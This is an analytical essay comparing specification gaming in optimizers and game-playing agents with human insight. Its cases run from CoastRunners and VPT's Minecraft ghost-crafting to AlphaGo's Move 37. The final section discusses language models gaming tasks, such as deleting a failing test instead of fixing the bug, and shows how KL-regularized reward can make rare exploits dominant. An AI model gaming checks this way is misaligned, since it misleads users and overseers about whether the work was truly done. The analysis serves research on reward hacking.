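| Teach teams of units to win battles in StarCraft II | Units let enemy shields recover so that they could earn more reward for damaging them | Close the loophole with the shields | Units ran out of the area that the learning program controlled, and the game's built-in AI fought for them |
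| Teach agents to play hide-and-seek | Hiders picked up a wall and backed away behind it forever | Add boundaries and penalize leaving the area | Hiders pushed ramps out through the boundary, and seekers surfed on boxes |

The jumping creatures do not fit well with a reading of these sequences as transfer, in which a search learns to ignore the designer's wishes and then does so again in a new way. Peter Krcah, who evolved them, changed the score for a new set of experiments. If those experiments started from new random creatures, as is usual, the somersaulting creatures inherited nothing from the towers.

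A better explanation is that each repair put only part of the designer's assumption into the task. Krcah wanted the creatures to push themselves off the ground. His new score ruled out standing still, but it did not distinguish jumping from falling over. A person told that towers did not count could infer what Krcah had in mind and would probably guess that somersaults did not count either, but the search received only different scores.

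The programs keep to the limits that people manage to build in, which would be surprising if they had a general ability to get around rules. Once Karl Sims had fixed the faults in his simulator, his virtual creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed its laws of physics. Charles Ofria, who ran the experiment with the digital organisms, eventually succeeded by tracking each lineage and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. In another case, a single repair was enough. A programmer rewarded a program for finding new screens in the game *Pokémon Red*, and it stayed in the starting town beside some animated water and flowers, which kept producing slightly different images. He raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the program went on to explore the rest of the map.

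A series of exploits also partly reflects the task. If a simulator has many faults, any thorough search will find several of them, even a search by a person who knows exactly what the designer wants. So having to repair a task repeatedly is good evidence that it did not contain the whole assumption, but doesn't show what was in the solver. To learn that, we still have to check the encoding, the variation and, in reinforcement learning, the policy.

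People sometimes look for the missing assumption in the algorithm when it is missing from the score. William Punch worked with physicists looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and used their model of the forces between atoms as the score. The evolutionary algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists asked why his algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model had not covered that case. The physicists changed the model to forbid it, but the next results violated a different law, and the collaboration ended.

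## The limits a blind search does have

A search can have limits of its own even if it never held the designer's assumption, and this is the best reply to the claim that an optimizer has nothing to relax. Nearly every optimizer favours some candidates over others, and some of these biases weaken during a run. But a bias isn't necessarily an assumption, and if it is, it may not be the designer's.

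### Why a successful search needs a bias

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that any two search algorithms do equally well on average across all possible scoring functions, if repeat tests of the same candidate are not counted. The result covers both evolutionary algorithms and random search. Averaged this way, an algorithm that moves towards better scores does no better than one that moves towards worse scores.

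To see why, suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and each scores either 0 or 1. There are eight ways to assign the scores. If a search tries A and it scores 1, four of the eight remain possible. B scores 1 in two of those four, and so does C, so the result for A gives no reason to try one before the other. The same holds whichever candidate the search tries first and whatever it scores, so no rule for choosing the next candidate can do better than guessing.

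The computer scientist Tom Mitchell had made a similar argument in 1980 about programs that learn a category from examples. If a program considers every possible rule that fits the examples, half of those rules put any given new item in the category and half leave it out. The program can classify the item only if it has some reason besides the examples to prefer certain rules, and Mitchell called any such reason a bias.

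Real problems are not an even sample of all possible scoring functions. In them, similar candidates often get similar scores, which is why making small changes to a good candidate is usually worthwhile. Wolpert and Macready describe good performance as a match between the algorithm and the problems it is used on. They add that a problem's structure can justify choosing a particular algorithm only if someone knows the structure and picks an algorithm that fits it.

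So a program that reliably beats random search on some family of problems must have a bias that suits them. But the bias only has to suit the scoring function as written, so the program need not hold the designer's assumption. An exploit also scores well under that function. In CoastRunners, a tendency to repeat whatever has just earned points suits the scoring very well, and it can lead a boat to the lagoon. A bias can even favour the solution that people find strange, as it did for the light-seeking robots that mostly spun.

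The theorems do not show that every search has a constraint to relax, either. Random sampling, for example, is a search that need not favour some of the things it can express over others. We have to examine a particular program to find out whether it has a relevant limit.

### When the encoding rules something out

The firmest limits come from the encoding. Utgoff and Mitchell pointed out that if a learning program's fixed language for describing concepts is a poor fit, the program may be unable to describe the right concept, and therefore unable to learn it. Trying again does not help, because every attempt uses the same language.

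One proposed framework lets a program extend its own language, using several sources of knowledge to suggest plausible additions. Gordon and desJardins treat changes of bias in general as a higher-level search, in which the program looks for a better bias instead of a better answer.

A program of this kind could relax a designer's assumption. With four missionaries and four cannibals, the river crossing is impossible in a boat for two. A program that uses Amarel's three numbers could establish this by trying every legal sequence of crossings. If it then added a term for some other way across and found the bridge, it would have removed Amarel's assumption in response to failure. This would be a very clear case of constraint relaxation, because the assumption had been a hard limit on the search.

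Most of the optimizers behind the famous exploits could not do anything like this. Thompson's circuits, for example, were encoded as 1,800-bit strings in every generation.

### Crossing a fitness valley

Other solutions can be encoded but are very hard to reach from where the search begins. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues studied this in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* using digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for the energy they need to run. Each population started from identical organisms, 50 instructions long, that could copy themselves but not perform any logical operations.

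Organisms obtained energy faster if they performed any of nine operations on strings of 0s and 1s. The easiest doubled an organism's rate, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and marks the positions where they match. The organisms' only logical instruction was *nand*, and EQU requires using it at least five times, in coordination with other instructions. No single mutation of the ancestor could produce even the easiest operation.

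EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In principle, 16 mutations would have been enough, but the successful lineages took 51 to 721 steps, where a step is a generation in which the offspring differed from its parent.

In the population that the researchers traced most closely, EQU appeared at step 111. The mutation at step 110 had destroyed the ability to perform NAND, a simpler operation, and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed this mutation in the first organism that could perform EQU, the organism lost EQU. The lineage had crossed a fitness valley, a stretch in which candidates score worse than those on either side. Lenski and colleagues found the same dependence in two other populations, so at least three of the 23 needed a step that was harmful when it happened. They tested only the mutation immediately before EQU, so earlier harmful steps may have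 mattered too.

The limits on the search stayed just as strong throughout. Selection still penalized the loss of NAND, and copying errors remained random. Only two organisms ever had the damaged program, and a descendant of theirs acquired EQU before selection could eliminate the line. In the waiting-time model's terms, this was a long wait for an unlikely combination.

The rewards for simpler operations made EQU much easier to reach, although no particular one was essential. In 36 versions of the environment, one or two of the simpler operations earned nothing, and EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations (34 percent). It evolved in 46 percent when every operation earned a reward, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.08).

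### When the score leads to a dead end

Sometimes the score keeps a search away from the solution. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get out, you first have to push your fingers together, which seems to make things worse, so a search that rewards only visible progress towards freedom would keep pulling.

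They tested this with simulated robots in a maze. The usual approach rewards a robot for getting closer to the goal. In a deceptive maze, a dead end may lie closer to the goal than the early parts of the correct route, so selection favours robots that drive into the dead end and stay there. This is a local optimum, where every small change lowers the score even though much better solutions exist elsewhere.

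Novelty search ignores the goal and rewards a robot for behaving differently from earlier robots. Once the population has tried a dead end many times, going there again earns little reward, so selection favours robots that end up somewhere new. Novelty search produced robots that reached the goal in significantly fewer trials than a search that rewarded closeness to it. In harder mazes, novelty search nearly always succeeded, while the search that rewarded closeness almost always failed. Novelty search also evolved simulated two-legged robots that walked further than those selected for walking far.

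A population stuck in a dead end is much like a person drawing lines around the edge of the nine-dot square. Both keep taking steps that count as progress by a misleading measure. This resemblance fits Ormerod and MacGregor's theory better than the idea that people forbid themselves to leave the square, because the robots had no rule against the correct route.

Lehman and Stanley, however, found the way out by changing the score between experiments. No population switched to seeking novelty after failing to reach the goal. The old score rested on the assumption that getting closer to the goal is a good guide to eventually reaching it, and the researchers dropped that assumption. They argue that the fault may lie in pursuing the objective and not in the search algorithm.

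Some optimizers do drop a limit on their search when they get stuck. Wolpert and Macready mention a simple method that examines the neighbours of its current candidate and moves to the best one. A common extension makes it jump to a random untried candidate once it has run out of neighbours around a local optimum. The method can therefore propose only neighbours until it gets stuck, at which point the extension removes that limit.

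The jump may still count as relaxation even though a programmer wrote the rule for it, because people do not choose how their minds respond to failure either. A better reason to doubt the parallel is that the jump does not change how the method searches afterwards. The method goes back to trying only neighbours and will get stuck at the next local optimum just as easily, whereas people who have accepted one tautology usually solve the next in seconds. The jump also discards everything about the current candidate, including whatever was right about it.

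### Habits acquired through training

A neural network can also acquire limits as it learns. Networks that have trained for a long time sometimes become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues described a related problem in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where an agent learns so much from its earliest experiences that it makes poor use of later ones. They trained a fresh network on the stored experience of a failing agent, and it learned well, so the obstacle was in the first agent's network rather than in its experience.

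Their remedy is to periodically reset part of the network to random values while keeping the stored experience. This weakens a limit the search had acquired. However, the resets happen on a schedule, whether or not the agent is stuck, so they are more like a teacher telling a student to start again than a student reaching an impasse.

An experiment on pigeons is a closer parallel. Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984), in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, adapted a famous test in which chimpanzees moved a box under a hanging banana and climbed on it. They taught pigeons to push a box towards a green spot and, separately, to climb onto a fixed box and peck a toy banana above it. In the test, the banana hung out of reach and the box stood elsewhere. The pigeons hesitated, tried a few things, then pushed the box under the banana and climbed up. All but one did so within minutes, and that one succeeded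 soon after the experimenters turned off an extra light.

Colin and Belpaeme (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Insight in the Artificial Pigeon*, simulated this on a ten-by-ten grid. Twenty artificial pigeons practised the two skills until they succeeded in 90 percent of attempts. Another 20 reached the same level and then practised for 150,000 more steps, and 20 had no practice. All of them then faced the banana test repeatedly, with the objects in random places.

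Unlike the real pigeons, few of the artificial ones solved the test on their first try. Colin (2020), in *Intentions and Creative Insights*, reports that those without practice took about 337,000 steps on average to reach a success rate of 90 percent, those with moderate practice 7,000, and those with extra practice 39,000. Many in the last group did badly for a while and then improved rapidly.

The extra practice seems to have caused most of this delay, because the two practised groups had the same learning algorithm, actions and test. The delay is therefore much better evidence for an acquired limit than the late appearance of an exploit, which usually has no comparison group. Colin and Belpaeme compare the delay to mental set in people, where experience with one kind of problem can interfere with solving another. However, the improvement was sudden only compared with learning from scratch,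 and practice still helped far more than it hurt.

The learning method shows how failure could weaken a habit. One network, the actor, chooses actions, while another, the critic, estimates how much reward lies ahead. After each action, the program calculates an error:

δ = R + γ × V(next) − V(now)

*R* is the reward, *V* is the critic's estimate for a situation, and *γ* is a discount on future reward, set to 0.9 in this experiment. A negative error makes the action less likely in similar situations. Suppose the critic's estimate is 6 for both the current situation and the next one, because pushing the box that way used to bring reward. If no reward arrives, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 6 = −0.6, and the push becomes less likely. If both estimates are 0 and no reward arrives, the error is 0, and this rule changes nothing.

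On this account, failure loosens a habit only in a program that had learned to expect success. This is close to representational change theory, in which constraints also come from past experience. Colin suggests that the artificial pigeons were learning from failure during the impasse, and found that they made many small errors of this kind both then and when they improved.

It is less clear that the extra practice produced a specific constraint. The pigeons may have been slow because they were still looking for a green spot, or because their networks had become worse at learning in general (loss of plasticity). Colin and Belpaeme conjecture that a pigeon finds the solution once it treats the banana like the spot, but they say this is hard to verify in a neural network. To distinguish the two explanations, one could give the same pigeons an equally hard task that does not conflict with their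 old habits. If extra practice slowed them down there too, the problem would be loss of plasticity rather than a particular assumption they had to relax.

Even if they did have a specific constraint, it came from their own practice with the spot, not from the designer. The solution also wasn't an exploit, since the researchers wanted them to push the box under the banana.

### A program designed to have insights

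Colin had earlier asked what kind of program could have insights in the psychological sense. In *Hierarchical reinforcement learning as creative problem solving*, Colin, Belpaeme and colleagues (2016) argue for judging creativity by the process rather than the product. By their standard, a computer that finds a brilliant answer by checking every possibility has not been creative. They look for a program that can change the space it is searching.

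Their candidate is hierarchical reinforcement learning, which Vigorito and Barto had already used as a model of creative behaviour in *Hierarchical Representations of Behavior for Efficient Creative Search*. The program learns a set of skills, called options. Each option has its own policy, along with rules for when it can start and when it ends. A higher-level policy chooses between options much as an ordinary agent chooses between single actions. Each option can use its own description of the situation.

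Colin and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach a point on the other side of a wall. One of its options steers by coordinates and doesn't represent walls. If the robot starts with this option, it keeps bumping into the wall while making small adjustments to its route, and may run out of time. Another option, available from the start, follows walls and gets there at once, but the robot can't reach the solution while it is using the first option.

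Now suppose each failure lowers the robot's estimate of the first option, until it switches to the second. The switch changes what the robot notices, which actions it considers, and what it expects to work, so it meets the conditions for constraint relaxation. The design might also reproduce the effect of scope. Adjusting a route within an option changes much less than replacing the option, so the robot would probably try small adjustments first.

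Colin and colleagues argue that the robot's novelty lies in applying an unlikely skill to a new problem, and that the skill usually needs further adjustment afterwards. This seems a fair reply to a sceptic who might object that the robot only picks from skills it already has, because people who solve the tautology puzzle also already knew that a plus sign consists of two sticks.

They leave open the harder question of how long the robot should keep trying one option before switching. If it switches whenever another looks slightly better, it will go back and forth without giving either a proper try, but if it almost never switches, it will stay at the wall.

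Colin built artificial pigeons with separate networks for pushing and climbing, and a controller that chose between them, but they did not show the expected insight. They needed about 150,000 steps to master the banana test, or 124,000 with an added incentive to stay with one skill for longer. This was faster than starting with no practice, but far slower than the 7,000 steps that a single network needed after moderate practice.

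Part of the trouble was unstable learning. When the controller and the skills learned at the same time, new learning probably overwrote the old skills, so Colin froze the skills for the first 40,000 steps to let the controller settle. But the test required the pushing skill to adapt from the green spot to the banana, which it could not do while frozen. Colin concludes that the experiment neither confirmed nor refuted the idea. It does show that the ability to switch between representations is not enough. The ordinary network, which had no such mechanism, behaved more like an insightful solver.

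### Whose limit gives way

The cases differ both in what brought about the change and in where the limit came from.

| Change | What brings it about | Where the limit came from |
|---|---|---|
| A lineage of digital organisms crosses a fitness valley | A lucky pair of mutations | No limit weakens |
| A maze search rewards novelty instead of closeness to the goal | Researchers rewrite the score | The researchers' idea of progress |
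| An agent's network is partly reset | A schedule | The agent's early training |
| A local search jumps to a random candidate | Running out of neighbours | The programmer's search method |
| An artificial pigeon with extra practice masters the banana test | Probably the absence of expected reward | The pigeon's own practice |
| A robot switches from coordinates to following walls | Repeated failure, if the design works as intended | Skills from earlier tasks |
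| A planning program adds a bridge to its language | Failure to find a crossing, if someone builds it that way | The designer's encoding |

It is fair to say that a search relaxed a limit if the limit was part of the search and weakened during the run. The local search did this in a weak sense, and the artificial pigeons probably did too. Neither case supports the insight model of exploits, because neither limit was an assumption about what the designer would accept. When researchers delete a limit, as they did with the simulated humanoid's fall rule, the researchers relaxed it, not the search.

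A program can relax the designer's assumption only if the designer first put it into the search, deliberately or not. The designer can do this through the starting point as well as the encoding. Suppose an engineer wants a robot to walk, and starts an evolutionary search with copies of a good walking gait instead of random settings. All the early candidates walk on their feet, and small mutations mostly produce other ways of walking. If the population later consists of robots that slide along on their backs, the search started with the engineer's assumption and lost it.

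Even this might happen for a different reason than it does in people. Sliding could spread simply because one mutant slid and scored well while the walkers were still improving. In human insight, failure widens the search before the solution appears. To check for this in the robots, one could record the mutants in runs where walking had stopped improving and count how many slid before any slider had scored well. If the mutation rate is fixed and the population still walks in the same way, that number should not rise. It might rise if the algorithm makes larger mutations when progress stalls, and then the comparison with insight would be much stronger.

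Training a program to imitate people also gives it a starting point that contains human assumptions, even if engineers don't write the first gait by hand.

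## Game-playing systems trained on human play

DeepMind built one champion Go program that learned from human games and another that did not, so comparing them can help show what happens to the assumptions a program picks up from human play.

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves, so no program can check every line of play. People rely instead on patterns and proverbs, such as the one that the second line from the edge is "the route to defeat". They also memorize joseki, standard sequences that they consider balanced for both sides.

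DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Insightful artificial intelligence* (Halina, 2021) describes how it learned. Its policy network, which gives each possible move a probability, first trained to predict professionals' moves, using 28.4 million positions from 160,000 games. It came to predict an expert's next move correctly 56 percent of the time. It then played 30 million games against earlier versions of itself, and training adjusted it towards winning. A separate value network learned to estimate the chance of winning from any position.

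AlphaGo's policy network learned from human games to give low probabilities to moves that experts avoid, so Go convention became a soft limit on its play.

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by reinforcement, with no human games and no knowledge of Go beyond the rules. It started by playing random moves against itself. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. Removing the human games may not account for the whole difference because, as Halina notes, AlphaGo Zero also had one network instead of two and used tree search during training as well as in matches. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended AlphaGo Zero's method to those two games.

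### How a search can override convention

Before each move, AlphaGo ran a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulated many possible continuations, rather than simply playing the move its policy network rated highest. Each simulation followed a path of moves from the current position, added a new move at the end, and estimated who would win from there. The estimate combined the value network's output with the result of a quick simulated game. The search then used this estimate to update the value of every move on the path.

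To decide which move to follow in a simulation, the search adds the move's average result so far to an exploration bonus:

bonus = c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here *P* is the move's prior, the probability that the policy network gives it. *N* is the number of times the search has visited the position, *n* is the number of times it has tried the move, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Trying a move increases *n*, which shrinks the move's bonus. Each visit to the position increases *N*, so the bonus of an untried move keeps growing.

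The table compares two moves, with *c* set to 5. The conventional move has a prior of 0.5 and has received half of the visits. The unconventional move has a prior of 0.0001 and has received none.

| Visits to the position | Bonus of the conventional move | Bonus of the unconventional move |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a bonus of 0.5 equals the difference in value between an even position and one with a 75 percent chance of winning. A search that runs long enough will therefore try the unconventional move, however well the conventional one scores.

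The search can take a very long time to try an unconventional move. Suppose the conventional move's average result is 0.1 better than the value the search assigns to the untried move. If we ignore the conventional move's own bonus, which is small by then, the search tries the other move once 0.0005 × √N exceeds 0.1, which takes 40,000 visits. With a prior ten times lower, it would take 4 million. Positions several moves ahead get far fewer visits than the current one, so in practice the search can still fail to try unconventional moves there.

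After the first try, the unconventional move's bonus halves, and further visits depend on how well the move does in simulations. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. A low prior can therefore delay the first try of a good move, but the results of trying it can then outweigh the prior.

This partly resembles human constraint relaxation. The search spends most of its early effort on the usual moves, and it turns to an unusual one sooner if those do badly. If the gap in the example were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the first try would come after 10,000 visits instead of 40,000. But the bonus also grows when the usual moves do well, so the search can try an unusual move without reaching an impasse. The search also doesn't change the policy network, so the unusual move has the same low prior when a similar position comes up, whereas in people the change usually carries over.

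### Move 37

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's Move 37 was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. Dharna and colleagues reprint an interview in which David Silver, who was with DeepMind's team in Seoul, explains that players learn to make this move only on the third or fourth line. Some thought the person placing stones for AlphaGo had made a mistake.

*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports second-hand that AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would make the same move. Silver's account and a newer one by Marc Lanctot, who watched from DeepMind's London office, confirm that the move astonished people, but neither gives a figure. AlphaGo could plausibly have produced the number, since its policy network was first trained to predict human moves.

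If the figure is right, human players were avoiding the move, not just failing to come across it. With 36 stones on the board, about 325 points were empty. Someone choosing among them at random would have picked this one about 30 times as often as the estimated rate for a human player.

The convention against Move 37 may have weakened during training, before the search began. The policy network had also learned from self-play, which may have raised the move's prior above the 0.0001 estimated for a human. At 0.0001, the search might have needed tens of thousands of visits to the position before trying the move once, unless the usual moves looked poor. With a higher prior, it would have needed far fewer. Comparing the network's prior for Move 37 before and after self-play would show how much of the change came from training and how much from the search.

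AlphaGo's other habits suggest that training, as well as search, led it away from human convention. Halina reports that it regularly left a joseki unfinished to play elsewhere, and that players credit it with a new joseki, the "giant crawl", which runs along the supposedly disastrous second line. These regular departures are easier to explain if training had raised the network's priors for such moves than if the search had to overcome a tiny prior every time.

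Halina quotes a passage in which Lucas Baker, a DeepMind engineer, and Fan Hui, a professional Go player, praise AlphaGo for "a lack of preconceptions". The phrase suits AlphaGo Zero much better. AlphaGo had learned from 160,000 human games, so it had many preconceptions, even if it later lost some.

### Conventions that AlphaGo Zero found for itself

AlphaGo Zero also arrived at human conventions, although nobody had shown it any. Silver recalls that over 40 days of training it discovered the joseki that people play, then dropped some in favour of its own. So a program can play like a person without having learned from people, because some conventions are good moves that any strong learner is likely to find.

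When AlphaGo Zero favoured a joseki, it presumably gave the alternatives lower probabilities, which would have been a soft limit acquired from its own games. The limit later weakened. Silver describes the process as a steady accumulation of "micro discoveries", in which the program tries new strategies and keeps using whatever works. In this description, the program reaches no impasse and finds something better while the old joseki still works.

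AlphaGo started with human conventions, unlike AlphaGo Zero, but both programs ended up breaking them. A spectator could not have told from the moves alone which program had started with them.

People may also avoid a strategy they have thought of. In 2022 Meta released Diplodocus, a program that plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players may not talk. Dharna and colleagues point out that although its training included substantial human priors, it still found strategies that experienced players would usually avoid. It played Germany, traditionally an army-based power, mainly as a naval one, which left its border with France weak.

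Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop a related program, suspects that adopting this opening would improve his average results. He still doesn't play it, because he hates the idea of throwing away a game that he would otherwise do well in. He prefers more consistent results, while the program's training rewarded only the average. So when a program breaks a convention, people may have been following it by preference, rather than because they couldn't think of an alternative.

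### Ghost-crafting in Minecraft

A program that learned from human Minecraft players found an exploit, and a change in its training on human play seems to be why. AlphaGo's Move 37 was not an exploit.

Minecraft players gather materials and use them to craft tools. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) set out to build an agent that plays the game with a mouse and keyboard. They paid people to play while software recorded their actions, then used the recordings to train a model to infer a player's actions from video. That model labelled about 70,000 hours of online videos. A second network, the foundation model, learned from the labelled videos to predict what a human player would do next. The researchers then trained the foundation model further on about 3,000 hours of video from the first few minutes of play to make an early-game model.

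They then trained each model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for obtaining the items that lead to a diamond pickaxe. An agent that started from random settings earned almost no reward. Even when an agent is facing a tree, it must attack 60 times in a row to collect one log, and a policy that attacked half the time would have a 1 in 2⁶⁰ chance of doing this. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, argued that imitating people should be a much better starting point than acting at random.

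Dharna and colleagues report that when the researchers trained the foundation model in this way, it learned to "ghost-craft" a crafting table. If a player clicks on an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory although the player never crafted it. The player can't use it, but the reward function counted it as real. The agent got the reward for the crafting table, but then had no real table on which to make a pickaxe. The early-game model did not have this problem.

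The 2022 paper is more positive about the foundation model. In the run it describes, the agent learned to mine iron ore, which requires a real pickaxe, but failed to smelt it. Baker and colleagues think the model was initially too unlikely to use a furnace correctly. Dharna and colleagues, by contrast, say the agent failed to learn even what it needed to make a pickaxe, and that the researchers blamed ghost-crafting. The two accounts may describe different runs.

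### Whether the human prior acted as a constraint

The researchers suspected that the early-game model avoided ghost-crafting because it had a stronger prior for gathering resources and making tools. This prior could have worked as a soft limit, because people starting a new game generally make a real crafting table, and a model trained to imitate them might rarely click on the table and close the inventory too soon.

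But the prior could also have helped by making real crafting more common. A ghost table and a real table each earned one point, but a real table also let the agent get a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe and a furnace, worth four more points in total. An agent that makes real tables often enough will find those rewards, and training will then favour real tables over ghost ones. Dharna and colleagues give much the same explanation for why a skilled agent that rediscovers the trick abandons it. If this explanation is right, the early-game model needed only enough skill to find the larger rewards, without any constraint against the exploit.

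The second explanation seems more likely to me to be sufficient, but the published results do not rule out the first.

A researcher could test this before any reinforcement learning by counting how often each model clicks and closes too soon. If the rate is much lower for the early-game model, its prior was limiting the exploit; if the rates are equal, skill is the better explanation.

Human habits did limit the agent in another experiment from the same project. Baker and colleagues trained a version that took written instructions. When it had the materials for a stone pickaxe but was told to make a wooden one, it often made the stone one. The researchers think that human players' usual crafting order influenced it more than the instruction did.

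The researchers also built a soft limit into the training on purpose. They penalized the agent for drifting away from the pretrained model:

penalty = ρ × KL(pretrained policy, current policy)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they match. The weight *ρ* started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05 percent after each round of training, reaching roughly 0.027 after about 4,000 rounds. The pull towards human behaviour therefore weakened on a fixed schedule.

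Removing this limit made the agent worse. With the penalty, the early-game model learned to make a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent of its ten-minute games. Without it, the agent never got beyond logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. Baker and colleagues attribute this to the agent forgetting skills that had not yet earned any reward while it was learning to chop wood. Dropping an assumption gives people more options in insight puzzles, but this agent kept more options by staying close to human behavior.

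A system can even learn the means for an exploit by imitating people. The foundation model could reach the recipe book because it had learned from human players, while an agent that started from random settings could not reliably collect wood. Cicero, Meta's program for the full game of Diplomacy, is a similar case. Its designers made it send only messages that matched its plans. Zijlstra saw that it sent nothing when no such message would help, and in the next round often apologized for not having seen the other player's message in time. He presumes it learned this excuse from people, who often say such things after a silence.

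### Judging the result or the process

Whether Move 37 was an insight depends partly on whether one judges the move itself or how AlphaGo found it. The philosopher Margaret Boden calls a product creative if it is novel, surprising and valuable, and by that definition the move was creative regardless of how AlphaGo found it.

Halina examines the process by the standards psychologists use to judge insight in animals. She considers two abilities central: working through a plan mentally before acting, and understanding general properties of objects, such as rigidity, well enough to use them in new situations.

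Research on a crow called Betty shows why the process matters. Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Researchers thought she might understand how hooks work. Others later found that crows of her species make hooked tools in the wild, so she may have made an equally useful hook by following a natural routine.

Halina argues that AlphaGo has something like the ability to plan. Its tree search tests moves in simulation before choosing one, and the exploration bonus leads it to test moves that its training did not favor. But she argues that it lacks general understanding. It could not play even slight variants of Go, such as Tibetan Go, which gives extra points to a player who holds all four corners. People usually adapt to such changes easily. AlphaGo Zero has the same weakness, since what it learned applies only to the standard game.

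Human experts may depend on narrow knowledge too. In *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, Gobet and Sala (2019) cite strong evidence that skills do not carry over to very different fields, and speculate that creativity may depend partly on recognizing rare patterns within one field. This weakens the case for requiring broad understanding, but it is a weak defense of AlphaGo, because a Go player who can't compose music can still cope with an extra rule about corners.

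Halina's standard also differs from that of representational change theory, under which the solver must first be stuck and then come to see the problem differently. AlphaGo does badly by that standard as well. Its policy network represented every position using the same 48 features, such as the colour of each stone and the number of empty points next to it. Move 37 required only a different estimate of a move that had always been available, not a new representation of the board.

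### Whose insight it was

Halina denies that AlphaGo has the kind of insight found in animals, but she credits it with what Boden calls transformational creativity, which changes a conceptual space so that previously impossible ideas become possible. *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI* lists this as one of three kinds of creativity. The other two are combining familiar ideas in new ways and exploring an existing conceptual space.

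Boden defines a conceptual space as a disciplined way of thinking that is familiar to and valued by a social group. On that definition, the space that AlphaGo transformed belonged to Go players, who had treated a shoulder hit on the fifth line as a mistake and then stopped doing so. Halina's claim can therefore be true even if nothing comparable changed inside AlphaGo.

Gobet and Sala explain why people might need such help. In a chess experiment they describe, a familiar solution that came to mind first made it hard for experts to find a better one, lowering their playing strength by about one standard deviation relative to a control group. They think AI systems are less prone to such mental sets because they can use many different methods, some quite unlike human ones. That is plausible for AlphaGo Zero but too general, because a program that learns from people can acquire their mental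 sets, and the artificial pigeons with extra practice seem to have developed one of their own.

There is a good case for crediting the insight to AlphaGo, because it had learned the convention and found the move without anyone suggesting it. The people watching did not understand the move at first. Lanctot remembers that Lucas Baker, who was explaining the game to colleagues in London, paused when he saw it, and that they spent the next hour or two trying to work out AlphaGo's plan. They are very unlikely to have had the insight before the program made the move. AlphaGo was unaware of breaking a convention, but this does not weaken the case, since people can also relax a constraint unconsciously.

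The case for crediting the insight to people starts from AlphaGo Zero, which never studied a human game. If it had played the same move, the spectators would have been just as surprised and learned just as much. The move therefore looked like an insight because of the spectators' convention, regardless of what the program had started with. Go players also changed as representational change theory describes, by considering moves they had previously ruled out.

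It seems best to say that AlphaGo made the discovery and that the people who learned from it had the clearest insight. AlphaGo may have relaxed a soft limit of its own, but we would need to know how its priors changed during training to establish that.

Human play has changed since then. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* compares 300 years of human games with the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. People's moves had gradually grown closer to the program's, and agreement rose steeply after 2017, when such a program became publicly available. Players may have relaxed their old conventions, or they may have memorized the program's moves. Researchers could distinguish these by giving players unfamiliar positions in which the best move breaks an old convention. Players who had only memorized moves would do little better in these positions than players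 did before 2016.

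## Language models that know the intended rule

A language model picks up human habits from almost everything people write about, rather than from a single game, as a program trained on human Go or Minecraft does. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The text after a request usually reflects what the person wanted, including what they left unstated, so a model that predicts it well has learned a good deal about what people usually mean. Developers then train the model to give helpful answers. Many add reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks, because a computer can check the answers.

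The reply that the program had no assumption to drop is much less convincing for language models than it was for the CoastRunners boat. Someone who asks a language model to fix a bug should not need to explain that deleting the failing test is not a fix. Language models game specifications anyway, and Dharna and colleagues argue that pretraining can make the problem worse. One likely reason is that a model trained on a lot of writing about software has also learned many ways to defeat a test.

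We therefore have to ask whether the designer's assumption is a soft limit on the model or only information.

### How reward makes an unlikely exploit common

During reinforcement learning, developers often penalize a language model for drifting away from the version they started with, as the VPT researchers did with their Minecraft agent. Training then tries to maximize:

average reward − β × KL(new model, original model)

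This is the same KL measure as in the Minecraft penalty, but with the two models in the opposite order. The constant β sets the price of drifting. For any one prompt, the best possible result is:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results until they add up to 1. The formula follows because, at the optimum, reward − β × ln(new probability / old probability) must be the same for every answer. If it were higher for one answer, moving a little probability to that answer would improve the total.

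Suppose an exploit has an old probability of 0.000001 and a reward of 1, and the only alternative is an honest answer with a reward of 0. If β is 0.1, exp(1/β) is about 22,000. The exploit's weight is then 0.022, compared with about 1 for the honest answer, so its new probability is about 2 percent. If β is 0.05, exp(1/β) is about 485 million, and the exploit's new probability is 99.8 percent. The two answers are equally likely when β is about 0.072.

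A low starting probability therefore protects against the exploit less than one might expect. The exploit becomes more likely than the honest answer once its reward advantage exceeds about β × ln(1 / old probability), which is 13.8 × β in this example. If the exploit were another million times rarer at the start, the required advantage would only double.

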